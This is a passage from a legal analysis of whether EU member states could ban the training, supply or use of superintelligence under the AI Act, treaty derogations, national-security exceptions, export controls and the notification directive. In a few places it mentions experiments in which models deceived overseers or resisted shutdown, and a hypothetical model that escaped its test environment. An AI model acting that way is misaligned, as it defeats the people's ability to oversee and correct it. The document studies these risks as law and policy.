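The case that member states are free to ban training and internal use is weaker for the most capable models, because some of the Act's duties take effect before training ends. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk or "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers can know before training ends that a model will pass the computing threshold, according to recital 112, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Providers must therefore notify the Commission "when developing" such a model, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

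Notification gives the Commission information but no veto. The recital describes notification as a way for the AI Office to anticipate which models are coming to market. The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but that power does not expressly cover stopping a training run.

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from "the development" of those models, as well as from their supply and use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), as quoted by PPC Land, date a model's lifecycle from "the start of the large pre-training run" and include the provider's later development work in the same lifecycle. The law firm Freshfields connects this to recitals 114 and 115, which call for risk assessment and cybersecurity throughout the lifecycle.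 According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the obligations apply from the start of pre-training.

That conclusion fits awkwardly with Article 2(8). Even before the guidelines appeared, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) reported doubts about how far the Act mattered during development. The most likely way to reconcile the conclusion with the article is that the duties bind only companies that place a model on the market, but a company planning to do so has to prepare from the first day of training, because it could not assess on launch day the risks it had run a year earlier. In any case, the guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, which does not bind the Court and cannot extend the Act to what an article excludes.

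A developer challenging a national ban would find better support in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. In the parts relevant to training, which Pistillo quotes, signatories commit to managing risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including before it reaches the market. They may proceed with development only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. They also have to describe how they have used a model to develop other models, and which AI they plan to use to develop it further over the next six months.

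The chapter requires every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is the danger that advocates of a ban describe. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) also includes potential loss of control among the systemic risks that providers must assess and mitigate. The chapter also names the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

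A developer could therefore argue that the Union already has a rule for when training a dangerous model must stop. The provider decides under the AI Office's supervision, and a national ban would replace the provider's judgment with a flat prohibition. This is probably the best argument against the training ban, and it does not depend on a recital.

The argument's main weakness is that the Code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, as PPC Land reported, and a provider can show compliance by other adequate means. The Code can spell out duties that the Act creates, but it cannot extend the Act to new activities. The argument is also weak against a ban on models that nobody intends to market, because the duties in Articles 52 and 55 apply to providers, and the Act defines a model's provider as someone who places it on the market.

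For models that a company intends to sell, the outcome is less certain. A government could reply that rules on a product always influence how a company develops it, but don't give the company a right to develop it in any particular country. For example, EU safety standards affect a car's design years before the first sale, but they don't entitle the manufacturer to build a test track wherever it likes. This reply is weaker for a training ban than for a ban concerning land use or noise, because the training ban has the same aim as the Act's rules on systemic risk.

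A court might therefore uphold the ban only for models not intended for the market. A laboratory could then escape the ban by announcing a launch date, so a judge who noticed this problem might prefer to uphold or reject the training ban as a whole.

### When in-house use counts as supply

A company can benefit from a model without selling it. Pistillo uses "internal deployment" to mean that a developer makes a model or system available only within its own organisation. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. A laboratory that reached superintelligence might keep it internal and use it to design a more capable successor.

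Whether a member state could ban training and internal use before release depends on whether the Act already covers them, and the answer differs for systems and models. A company that gives its Paris staff an unreleased coding agent has probably put a system into service, since the term includes supplying a system for the company's own use. Article 2(8) then no longer excludes the system from the Act, and a national ban on using it would face the same objections as the general ban on use.

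The Act's rules for models apply only once a model is placed on the market, but Recital 97 partly covers internal use. When a provider integrates its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The chapter on general-purpose models would then apply to the model inside the coding agent in Paris. Most useful internal deployments integrate the model into a system, because a model needs tools, data and permissions before it can do much.

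Under the same recital, the obligations for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. A model that sorts the company's internal documents might qualify, but one that designs its next product is harder to classify. The company would say that it can serve its present customers without the model, while the AI Office could answer that the purpose of the work is to create the next product.

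An article of the Act covers internal systems, but the Act's coverage of the models inside them rests largely on a recital, so this time the limits on recitals favour the member state. The Act's definition of placing on the market requires a commercial activity, which does not naturally describe a company giving its own engineers access to a model. Pistillo considers a broader reading, under which any use in the provider's own business would count, but doubts that it fits the ordinary meaning of the words. That reading would also leave hardly any difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

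### What remains for a national rule on internal deployment

A member state has the most freedom to impose a ban where Article 2(6) applies, because systems built and used solely for scientific research stay outside the Act even after deployment. The Act does not define scientific research. Recital 25 distinguishes it from "product-oriented" research, and Pistillo looks for the boundary in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, research counts as scientific if it is done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Research aimed at developing a product or improving production counts as product-oriented.

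By analogy with REACH, the exemption would cover small models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the fault, but not work to make chips run more efficiently or to improve a commercial training method. The analogy is only a guide, since the AI Act does not refer to REACH and scientific projects can be very large, like the particle accelerator at CERN. The EU's data protection regulation also interprets scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded and applied work. But a laboratory that used superintelligence to build a better commercial model would have trouble claiming science as its sole purpose.

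A member state would have the most freedom to restrict a university's research system and much less to restrict a company's internal agent, which worries advocates of a ban more. California has a rule milder than a ban, which requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. Even a member state that copied this rule would have to show that Union law did not already impose such a duty for the same models.

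A government that wants to stop a company from using one model to build a more dangerous one might therefore do better to ban the training of the second model than the use of the first. The Act probably covers use of the first model because it is already in service, but Article 2(8) excludes the second model's training from the Act. The training ban would apply whether people or an AI system designed the training run.

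### Whether the training ban would survive

The training ban would probably survive a challenge based on the AI Act alone. Article 2(8) is clear and binding, while the main arguments against the ban depend on a recital, a voluntary code and an inference about why the legislature excluded research. The ban is most likely to survive for models that a developer does not intend to market, and less likely to survive for a commercial model with systemic risk, because Article 55 extends the provider's responsibility to risks from development.

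The ban would stand a better chance if the offence were training a model before its first deployment, regardless of any plan to sell it. If the ban also covered further training of a model already on sale, it would lose the protection of Article 2(8), and a developer could cite the Commission's view that such training is part of the marketed model's lifecycle. Covering real-world tests would also lose that protection, because the Act still applies to them.

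Scholars give reasons for caution. A court that shared the broad view of pre-emption in *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* might be reluctant to let member states regulate training. Christoph Winter, general editor of a new commentary on the Act's rules for general-purpose models, believes many of the most consequential provisions allow "more than one reasonable interpretation", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026).

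The Court of Justice does not appear to have interpreted Article 2(8), and a case would probably reach it only after a member state had passed a ban and a developer had challenged it. Until then, a government could reasonably think that its position on training would more likely than not prevail, but it could not be sure. Even if the Court held that the Act does not pre-empt the ban, the ban would still have to comply with the treaty rules on free movement.

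## Exceptions for stricter national rules and for national security

The AI Act very likely pre-empts the ban on supplying superintelligence, and probably most of the ban on using it. A government that wanted to keep these bans could ask the Commission for permission to depart from the Act, or argue that they concern national security, which the treaties leave to the member states. Short of a ban, its regulators can act against individual dangerous systems, and it can control exports.

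### Permission to depart from a Union law

Article 114 TFEU, the Act's legal basis, includes a procedure for derogation, or permitted departure from a Union rule. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), a member state may ask to keep a national rule that predates the Union's law (paragraph 4) or to introduce a new one (paragraph 5). The conditions for a new rule are much harder to meet.

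| | Keeping an existing rule | Introducing a new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted grounds | The needs listed in Article 36 TFEU, including public security and human health; the environment; the working environment | The environment or the working environment |
| New scientific evidence | Not required | Required |
| A problem specific to the country | Not required | Required, and the problem must have arisen after the Union adopted its law |
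| Notice to the Commission, with reasons | Required | Required |

The Court of First Instance explained the difference in *Land Oberösterreich v Commission* (2005). When the Union legislature writes a law, it knows the existing national rules and can take them into account. It cannot do that for rules a country introduces later, so these are more likely to undo what the legislature agreed.

The Commission has six months to approve or reject the national rule. It must check that the rule is not arbitrary discrimination, a disguised restriction on trade or an obstacle to the functioning of the internal market. In practice, the Commission applies the last condition by asking whether the obstacle is out of proportion to the aim. A literal reading would defeat every request, because any departure from common rules obstructs the market a little.

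If the Commission does not decide in time, the national rule counts as approved. The Treaty of Amsterdam introduced this automatic approval when it took effect in May 1999; the older text set no deadline. In *Kortas* (1999), decided under the older text, Sweden was prosecuting a shopkeeper for selling sweets with a colouring that a directive allowed. Sweden had asked to keep its ban years earlier and the Commission had never answered, but the Court of Justice held that Sweden could not enforce the ban while it waited. In 2010, under the newer text, the General Court annulled the Commission's rejection of a Polish law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) because the Commission had told Poland of its decision only after the six-month deadline.

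The Commission may extend its six-month deadline by up to six months, but only if the case is complex and there is no danger to human health. A government seeking to ban superintelligence would presumably claim such a danger, and if the Commission agreed, it would have to decide within the first six months.

The member state may not apply the rule until the Commission decides. The Court of First Instance confirmed that the state has no right to comment on the Commission's evidence before the decision, so the state has to make its whole case in its notification. If the Commission approves the rule, it must immediately examine whether to propose changing the Union law. Any other member state that thinks a government is misusing the procedure can take that government directly to the Court of Justice.

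### How Denmark, Austria and the Netherlands fared

Denmark asked to keep its existing limits on sulphites, nitrites and nitrates in food, which were stricter than those in a 1995 directive. It had voted against the directive because of this difference. Nitrites and nitrates preserve meat and prevent botulism, but they can also cause cancer. In 1999 the Commission refused the request because it considered the Danish limits disproportionate.

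The Court of Justice held that a country keeping an existing rule may rely on its own assessment of a health risk, according to the court's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-3/00* (2003). The country needs no new or different evidence, because people can legitimately disagree about an uncertain risk. But it must prove that its rule protects health better than the Union's and goes no further than necessary. Denmark won on nitrites and nitrates because the Commission had not taken enough account of an opinion in which the Union's scientific committee questioned the directive's limits. It lost on sulphites, where an earlier committee opinion indicated that the Union's limits were sufficient.

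In March 2003 Austria notified the Commission of a draft law from the province of Upper Austria. For three years, it would have banned planting genetically modified seed and releasing genetically modified animals for hunting and fishing. A Union directive already let companies sell GMOs once an authority had assessed the risks and given its consent. The European Food Safety Authority found no new scientific evidence in the Austrian file, and the Commission rejected Austria's request for an exception.

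Austria and the province then went to court and argued that Upper Austria had many small farms and much organic production. The Commission had answered that small farms exist in every member state, and the food authority had found no unusual ecosystems in the province. At the hearing, the province could not say whether anyone had recorded GMOs there. It said it feared their arrival because the member states' temporary agreement not to approve new ones was about to end. The Court of First Instance considered this too general to prove a specific problem. The applicants also invoked the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious risk before scientists have established how large it is. The court called that argument irrelevant, because the Commission had to refuse any request that failed one of the treaty's conditions.

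The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal (C-439/05 P) on 13 September 2007, according to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2007). Opponents of GMOs succeeded only in 2015, when the Union amended its directive to let member states ban the cultivation of approved crops.

The Dutch government had better evidence of a local problem. The Netherlands is densely populated, many of its people live beside busy roads, and much of its air pollution blows in from neighbouring countries. In 2005 it asked to limit soot from new diesel cars and small vans to 5 milligrams per kilometre, when the Union's limit was 25. The Commission refused, saying that the problem was not specific to the Netherlands and that the measure was disproportionate. It compared Dutch air in 2003 with that of other countries and said the Netherlands had not yet submitted official data for 2004. But the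 Commission had received those data almost three months earlier, and they showed pollution above the permitted levels in every zone of the country.

The CJEU's *Kingdom of the Netherlands v Commission of the European Communities* (2008) annulled the refusal because of that omission. The Court did not rule on what makes a problem specific to one country, and the Commission could have refused again after reading the data. By the time of the judgment, the Union had already adopted the 5-milligram limit for all member states, to apply to new types of car from September 2009.

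Denmark and the Netherlands both won because the Commission had neglected evidence. The Court gives the Commission wide discretion over the science but checks closely whether it considered everything relevant and explained its conclusion. A country with good scientific evidence can challenge a careless refusal on those grounds, but it must still meet the treaty's conditions.

### A superintelligence ban as a new rule

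No member state had banned superintelligence when the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and none appears to have done so by 8 July 2026, the date of the EU's amending regulation. The supply and use bans would therefore be new rules, and the government would have to meet every condition in paragraph 5.

New scientific evidence is the easiest condition to meet. Since June 2024, laboratories and outside testers have published many experiments in which advanced models deceived the people overseeing them or tried to avoid being switched off. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and an alert about loss of control would be very useful to a government. The Commission could still object that experiments on today's models prove little about superintelligence, which nobody has built. Researchers also disagree about how far these results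 can be extrapolated.

The evidence must also relate to the environment or the working environment. Public security and human health, the two reasons advocates of a ban give, are grounds only for keeping an existing rule. A government could argue that Article 191 TFEU includes protecting human health among the aims of the Union's environmental policy, and that human extinction would be a major environmental event. But Article 114 lists health separately from the environment, and its paragraph 8 sets out a procedure for new public health problems, in which the country tells the Commission and the Commission considers whether to propose Union measures. Reading health into "environment" would make that procedure largely pointless.

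The electricity and water that data centres use would at least be an environmental reason for a ban, but that reason would apply to all large-scale AI. It would not explain why a country had banned only the most capable kind.

The working environment gives governments slightly more room. In a 1996 case about working hours, the Court of Justice interpreted the term broadly, to include anything that can affect workers' health and safety. A government could use this ground to defend a ban on superintelligent systems in factories or hospitals, but not a ban on selling the same systems to the public. The Act already permits stricter national law that protects workers' rights when employers use AI.

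Paragraph 5 requires a problem specific to the member state, which probably rules out a ban on superintelligence, because advocates of a ban argue that superintelligence would endanger every country. Upper Austria failed this test because its farms resembled farms elsewhere. A small country might argue that it is unusually exposed because it can't control what laboratories abroad do. The Netherlands tried a similar argument about pollution from its neighbours, and the lower court rejected it. That judgment is weak authority, since the Court of Justice later set it aside on other grounds, but nothing suggests that the Court would have been more receptive to the argument.

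The problem must also have arisen after the Union adopted its law, which is difficult to show because the Act's recitals already mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in 2024. The Commission could reply that the legislature knew of the problem and chose to address it through evaluation and risk reduction. The government would have to show that the danger had changed in kind since then, for example because a model had acquired an ability that experts in 2024 did not expect for decades.

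Even then, the danger would not be specific to one country, so the Commission would almost certainly reject the request. A court would have little reason to overturn the rejection unless the Commission had overlooked important evidence, as it did in the Dutch case. The best chance under Article 114 might be that the Commission misses its deadline, but the government could not rely on that.

### Why an early training ban might face the easier test

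The training ban differs because the AI Act does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market. If that exclusion leaves member states free to ban training, a country could do so now without a derogation. It might need one later if the Union adopted rules on training under Article 114 that allowed what the country had banned.

By then the ban would be an existing rule. The government could rely on public security and human health, and after *Denmark v Commission* it could defend its own view of the risk without showing new evidence or a problem specific to its territory. It would argue that it had judged superintelligence too dangerous to build, while the Union had judged it safe enough under supervision. In that case, the Court accepted such a disagreement over cancer risks in ham and sausages, where scientists had far better data.

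Denmark's later experience suggests that each new Union law gives a country another chance to keep its old rules. In 2006 the Union revised its limits on nitrites, and Denmark again asked to keep its own. The European Commission's *National provisions notified by Denmark on the addition of nitrite* (2008) records that Denmark used the procedure for existing rules. The Commission approved the Danish limits for a fixed period and has renewed its approval several times since.

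A government that expects the Union to regulate training therefore has a reason to legislate first. If it legislates after the Union, it will have to meet the conditions that Upper Austria failed to meet. The Union legislature would also know about an early ban and could write an exception for it into the new law, so the country would not need to go through the procedure.

To get approval, a government that legislated early would still have to prove that the ban was necessary and that a licence or supervised training could not protect people equally well. The ban must also have been lawful when parliament passed it, because a country can hardly ask to keep a rule it had no power to make. If the Court of Justice decided that the AI Act already governs the training of commercial models with systemic risk, legislating early would help only the rest of the ban.

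The government could not apply the ban to anything the new Union law allowed until the Commission approved the ban, so a laboratory might be able to start a training run in the meantime. The government could reduce this risk by notifying the Commission as soon as the Union adopted its law, since new Union rules often begin to apply months or years after adoption.

### Action against an individual dangerous system

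Article 114(10) provides that Union internal-market laws should, in appropriate cases, contain a safeguard clause that lets member states take provisional measures for non-economic reasons, under Union control. The clause in the GMO directive let a country provisionally stop the sale of an approved product if new information showed that the product was a risk to health or the environment. Articles 79 to 82 of the AI Act have a similar function.

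Under Article 79, in the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a national market surveillance authority must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach of the Act, it must require the company to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority must take provisional measures to prohibit or restrict the system on the national market, and must notify the Commission and the other member states.

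The other member states' authorities and the Commission have three months to object to a national authority's measure against an AI system, or 30 days if the breach concerns a practice prohibited by Article 5. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in the other countries must restrict the system too. If one of them objects, the Commission decides under Article 81 whether the measure was justified, and the national authority must withdraw it if it was not. Under Article 80, an authority that disagrees with a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk can evaluate the system and require the provider to meet the high-risk rules. If the provider refuses, the authority can use the Article 79 measures.

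Article 82 goes further, because it covers systems that comply with the Act. As adopted in 2024, it applies when an authority finds that a compliant high-risk system still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must then require the company to remove the risk, and the Commission decides whether the measure is justified. Article 82 would be the natural provision to use if a superintelligent system controlling a power grid met every requirement and still seemed likely to escape its operators' control.

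A parliament could not use these powers to impose a general ban. An authority has to evaluate a particular system and give reasons that apply to it, so it can't declare in advance that every future system above some level of capability is too dangerous. The Commission can also overrule the authority. If the Commission agrees with the authority, the restriction extends to the whole Union. Either way the decision is a common one, so a country can't use the procedure to keep a separate rule of its own.

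The articles also leave out much of what a ban would cover. Article 82 applies only to high-risk systems, and a general assistant is not high-risk merely because it is very capable. None of the four articles lets a national authority order a company to stop training a general-purpose model or withdraw one.

The 2026 amendments narrowed the national role further by giving the AI Office exclusive competence over most of the leading laboratories' own assistants. National authorities still supervise the systems that other companies build on the laboratories' models. They also supervise businesses that use a laboratory's system, unless the business belongs to the same corporate group as the provider. They can enforce these businesses' duties under the Act, but those do not include a duty to stop using superintelligence.

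### National security in the treaties and the Act

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 2(3) of the AI Act therefore provides that the Act does not affect the member states' competences concerning national security, and that it does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

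The exclusion for military and security systems would not help with the imagined statute, because the exclusion depends on the AI system's purpose. A company that sells a superintelligent assistant to banks and hospitals is not selling it exclusively for defence. Because of the exclusion, however, the Act would not stop a government from deciding whether its own army may use superintelligence.

A government defending the ban would have to rely on the broader wording about national competences. It could argue that protecting the population from uncontrollable machines is a matter of national security, and that the Act must not affect such a decision "in any event". The imagined statute could copy the definition in Sobel's British bill, which refers to serious damage to national security. But the Court of Justice does not let a government exempt itself from Union law simply by citing security.

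France and Belgium required telecommunications companies to keep data on their customers' calls and movements, partly so that the security services could search the data for terrorists. Several governments argued that laws made for national security fell outside the Union directive protecting the confidentiality of communications, because the directive excluded state activities concerning security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice rejected that argument because the laws imposed duties on private companies, whose activities the directive regulated. If the security services had intercepted the communications without involving the companies, the directive would not have applied.

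The imagined statute would not qualify for an exception under that distinction, because it would restrict what private companies may sell and use, which is what the AI Act regulates.

A government could reply that Article 2(3) is broader than the exclusion in the older directive. It refers to competences as well as activities, and it applies "regardless of the type of entity" that a member state entrusts with security tasks. The legislature wrote it after *La Quadrature du Net*, so it may have wanted to give governments more room. But the phrase about entities most naturally describes private contractors that work for the security services. A laboratory that is barred from selling its product is not carrying out a security task for the state. A court could read the article more widely, but it would then have to explain what force the Act still had whenever a government described a commercial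 restriction as a security measure.

### What a government would have to prove

Even if the Court of Justice accepted that national security could justify a ban, the government would need evidence. In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including by preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country or directly threaten its population. Superintelligence as its critics describe it would easily count as such a threat.

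The Court then held that a government may order companies to keep everyone's data only while it faces a serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. In later cases the Court added that the threat must rest on sufficiently concrete circumstances, so a general and permanent risk is not enough. Those cases concerned privacy, so the Court might adapt the test for a ban on AI, but it would probably still ask what made the threat foreseeable now.

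The government would find it hard to answer that question for a permanent ban on a technology that does not yet exist. It would have a stronger case for a temporary order against a particular company, based on test results or intelligence about a particular model. A developer close to completing a model that had repeatedly broken out of its test environment would be a concrete circumstance. A forecast that somebody will build such a model within ten years is much less concrete, even if it proves right.

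*Commission v Austria* (C-187/16, 2018) shows that the measure must also be necessary. Austria had a single company, the former state printing works, print its passports, identity cards and other secure documents without the competitive tender that Union law required. It argued that a tender would put confidential information and the supply of genuine documents at risk. The Court accepted that Austria could define its essential security interests, but ruled against it because it had not shown that a tender would have made it impossible to protect those interests. Austria could have required every bidder to accept secrecy rules and security checks.

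For superintelligence, the equivalent question is whether licences, inspections or the AI Office's supervision could protect the country well enough. Advocates of a ban have a serious argument that inspecting such a system would not make it safe, because nobody knows how to control it. If a court accepted this, a ban would be easier to defend than Austria's printing contract. The Commission would answer that the Act already provides for evaluating and withdrawing dangerous models. It could add that the ban is harder to justify as necessary because banning supply in one country does little for that country's security while its neighbours use the same system.

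Article 346 TFEU gives governments two further powers. They may withhold information if they think disclosing it would harm their essential security interests. That would let a government keep intelligence about a model secret, but in *Commission v Austria*, which involved the same provision, Austria still had to justify its conduct. Governments may also take measures connected with producing or trading arms, munitions and war material. The Council listed these products in 1958. These measures may not distort competition in products that are not specifically military.

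In a 2012 case about a Finnish purchase of a turntable for testing electronic warfare equipment, the Court held that a product with civilian uses counts as war material only if its maker specially designed or adapted it for military purposes. A commercial model therefore doesn't qualify merely because an army could also use it. A country could probably use Article 346 to stop companies from building superintelligent weapons, but it could not use the article to ban an AI research assistant.

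Article 347 TFEU concerns emergencies such as war or a serious breakdown of public order, and requires member states to consult each other about how national measures affect the internal market. It might matter if a superintelligent system had already begun to cause a crisis, but it gives little support to a law meant to prevent one.

On present evidence, a general ban covering civilian companies would therefore probably not qualify as a national security measure. A narrow, temporary order is more likely to qualify, as are rules for a country's own agencies and their contractors. This conclusion is less certain than the one on Article 114, because the Court has never considered a technology that governments feared might escape human control. Judges might defer more to governments on such a threat than on the printing of passports.

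### National export controls

A member state has a clearer power to stop superintelligence from leaving the Union. Regulation 2021/821 controls exports of dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its main list of controlled items applies in every member state, but Article 9 also lets a country prohibit exports of unlisted dual-use items, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. The country must immediately notify the Commission and the other member states and explain its reasons, but it does not need their approval.

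Governments already use this power for advanced technology. The Netherlands introduced licences for some chipmaking machines in September 2023, and France did so for quantum computers and related equipment in March 2024.

A country could add superintelligent models to its own list. The most important files are a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which anyone needs to run a copy. Exporting includes sending software or technology electronically and making it available online to people outside the Union. A control could thus stop a laboratory from emailing its weights to a partner in Asia. It might also stop the laboratory from publishing them online, if the national rule did not copy the exemption in the Union's list for software in the public domain. It is less clear whether a company exports a model when it lets foreign customers use it remotely without giving them the weights.

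The power does not affect training, domestic sales or imports. It also does not generally cover transfers to other member states, because an export means sending an item out of the Union. A country may require a licence for a transfer within the Union if, among other conditions, the exporter knows that the item's final destination is outside the Union. Without that requirement, a laboratory could send its weights to another member state and export them from there, unless that state had its own control.

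Article 10 partly closes this gap. Once the Commission has published a national list, another member state can require a licence to export an item on it by telling the exporter that the item may be intended for uses that threaten public security or human rights. That second state's authorities have to know about the planned export in time and be willing to act. An export control would be most useful against a laboratory that wanted to send its model directly to a buyer abroad. The laboratory could still finish training the model and sell it throughout the Union.

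## Notification, free movement and court tests for a national ban

Even if the Court of Justice decided that the AI Act leaves member states free to ban superintelligence, a national ban would still have to pass the tests that EU law sets for almost any national law on a product or service. These tests begin while the law is still a draft.

### Notifying the draft

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/1535* (2015) requires member states to send the Commission any draft "technical regulation" before they adopt it. The Commission objected to Italy's AI bill under this procedure. Besides technical standards, the term covers laws that prohibit making, importing, marketing or using a product, or providing or using an online service. A chatbot subscription counts as such a service because the directive defines one as a service that a company normally provides for payment,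 at a distance, electronically and at the customer's individual request.

The supply ban therefore needs notification. The European Commission's *Case-law on Directive (EU) 2015/1535* describes a similar case, in which the Court held that Italy should have notified a law banning asbestos because it prohibited marketing and use. The procedure applies whatever the reason for a ban, since the Court has applied it to environmental measures too. In *Lindberg* (2005), a case about Swedish gaming machines, the Court held that a ban on use counts only if it allows no more than marginal use of the product. The imagined use ban meets this test because it allows no use at all.

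A parliament might leave the definition of superintelligence to a minister, who would later set the tests and the score. In *CIA Security* (1996) the Court held that a law is not a technical regulation if it merely empowers others to make rules and has no legal effect on individuals by itself. The member state would then need to notify the minister's rules rather than the parliament's law.

The training ban is harder to classify. It resembles a ban on manufacture if a model counts as an "industrially manufactured product", which is uncertain. Article 7(2) of the directive exempts bans on manufacture from the waiting period as long as they do not impede the free movement of products. The training ban would not stop anyone from importing a model, so parliament could perhaps pass it without waiting. The directive's definition of a technical regulation also has an exception for laws covered by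 Article 7, so a government could argue that it need not notify the ban at all, though skipping notification would be a large risk and would save only a little paperwork.

### The waiting period

After notifying a draft, a member state must postpone adopting it for three months from the day the Commission receives the text. This standstill can become much longer.

| Event during the first three months | Standstill for rules on products | Standstill for rules on online services |
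|---|---|---|
| No formal objection | 3 months | 3 months |
| The Commission or another member state issues a detailed opinion | 6 months | 4 months |
| The Commission announces that it intends to propose or adopt Union law on the matter | 12 months | No extension |
| The Commission finds that a proposal already before Parliament and Council covers the matter | 12 months | 12 months |

If the Council adopts its first-reading position during a 12-month standstill, the period is extended to 18 months. These longer periods end early if the Commission drops its plan or the Union adopts its law. In the second case, the national ban would have to be compatible with the new law.

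Superintelligence could fall into either column, though a government would prefer the one for services. Customers who reach a model over the internet use a service. A company that sells copies of the weights for customers to run themselves may be selling a product. In *The Software Incubator* (2021), the Court treated downloaded software with a perpetual licence as goods, though only for a directive on commercial agents. Since the supply ban covers both ways of selling, the government should expect the longer periods to apply to at least part of it.

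The Commission can therefore delay a national ban on products for a year by announcing that it will legislate, even if it doesn't plan a ban of its own. A plan for stricter testing of the most capable models might be enough, if it concerned the same matter.

The directive lets a member state skip the standstill in an emergency, when "serious and unforeseeable circumstances" concerning public health or safety force it to legislate without time for consultation. For online services it may also rely on public policy. The word "unforeseeable" is a problem for advocates of a ban because they have warned about superintelligence for years. The exception better suits a sudden event, such as the discovery that a laboratory in the country is weeks away from a model its own staff cannot control. The government must explain the urgency to the Commission, which can act against misuse.

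### Why an unnotified ban is useless

*CIA Security* established that a national court must refuse to apply a rule against anyone if the government failed to notify it as the directive requires. The company sold burglar alarms in Belgium and sued two competitors for telling customers that its system lacked the approval required by Belgian law. Belgium had never notified its approval rules. The directive does not mention this penalty, but the Court inferred it from the directive's purpose, because a duty to notify would achieve little if governments could enforce rules they had not notified to the Commission.

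In *Unilever* (2000) the Court extended the penalty to a law that Italy had notified but adopted during the standstill. A buyer had refused to pay for olive oil because its labels did not comply with the new law, and the Court held that the Italian judge could not apply that law to the contract. A government also cannot adopt its ban early on condition that the Commission later raises no objection. Italy tried this with a decree on plastic bags, adopted six days after notification, and the Court rejected the method in *Papier Mettler Italia* (2023).

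If a prosecutor charged a company director under an unnotified ban on supply, the judge would have to acquit. Under *Ince* (2016), failure to notify affects only the provisions that needed notification, so the rest of the statute would stand. Defendants cannot always rely on a failure to notify. In *Lemmens* (1998), a Dutch driver argued that the court should ignore his breath test result because the rules on the testing equipment had not been notified. The Court of Justice disagreed because the police's use of a breathalyser did not obstruct trade.

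### France's ban on social media for under-15s

France recently took a national technology ban through this procedure. In November 2025, the deputy Laure Miller tabled a bill that would have required social networks to refuse users under 15. According to Galissaire (2026), in *What France's Under-15 Social Media Ban Means for Europe*, the Conseil d'État, which advises the French government on draft laws, warned in January 2026 that the bill might conflict with the Digital Services Act, the EU's regulation on online platforms. Member states may not give platforms duties beyond those in that regulation, so Miller rewrote the bill to apply the prohibition to the children instead of the companies.

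The Senate then replaced the general ban with a list of forbidden services and required parental consent for the others. France notified this version. In its detailed opinion of 6 July, the Commission objected that France was creating a second system of supervision beside the Union's, but did not say that a minimum age was unlawful in itself. It also commented that a ban addressed to children could in practice force platforms to check everyone's age. In response, Parliament restored the general ban and removed the French regulator's enforcement powers. It adopted the law on 21 July, by 279 votes to 81 in the National Assembly (Journal de l'Économie, *Réseaux sociaux pour les moins de 15 ans*, 2026).

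That date alone may have caused trouble. *Interdiction des réseaux*, an AFP report in Le Courrier du Vietnam, said that France could not finalise the law before 10 August because of the EU procedure. The government could have answered that a law is not adopted until the president signs it. But a member state must also notify a draft again if it makes the text significantly more restrictive, and the general ban was wider than the Senate's list. A platform could have credibly argued that the law was unenforceable. Meineck's *EU-Kommission bremst Macron* (2026) reported that, a week after the vote, the Commission stressed that individual member states could not currently oblige platforms to check ages.

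No court had to decide these points, because the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck down the ban on 14 August. The Council accepted the aim of protecting children but, according to Xinhua's *Le Conseil constitutionnel français censure l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux* (2026), found the ban too general because it did not distinguish between platforms by their features, content or risks. It also found that the law did not protect the privacy of the adults who would have to prove their age.

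President Macron asked his prime minister for a new text, which the government hopes to pass by spring 2027, according to Phonandroid's *La loi qui devait interdire les réseaux sociaux* (2026). In September he also asked the Commission for a Union-wide ban (Stanciuc, *Macron asks Brussels for an under-15s social media ban*, 2026). On 11 November, Jones still described the French ban as proposed (*France's social media ban on under-15s 'likely ineffective'*, 2026).

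A ban on training superintelligence would differ in important ways, because the Digital Services Act does not govern model training and hardly anyone would need to prove their age or identity to comply. But the French parliament could not defend a general prohibition even with public support, an existing product and a decade of research on that product's effects.

### How a ban restricts free movement

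To be valid, a notified ban must still comply with the treaty freedoms, which apply to national laws that the Union has not pre-empted. Article 34 TFEU forbids restrictions on imports of goods from other member states, Article 56 forbids restrictions on cross-border services, and Article 49 protects companies that set up in another member state. The Court reads all three widely, so a law can breach them even if it treats domestic and foreign companies alike.

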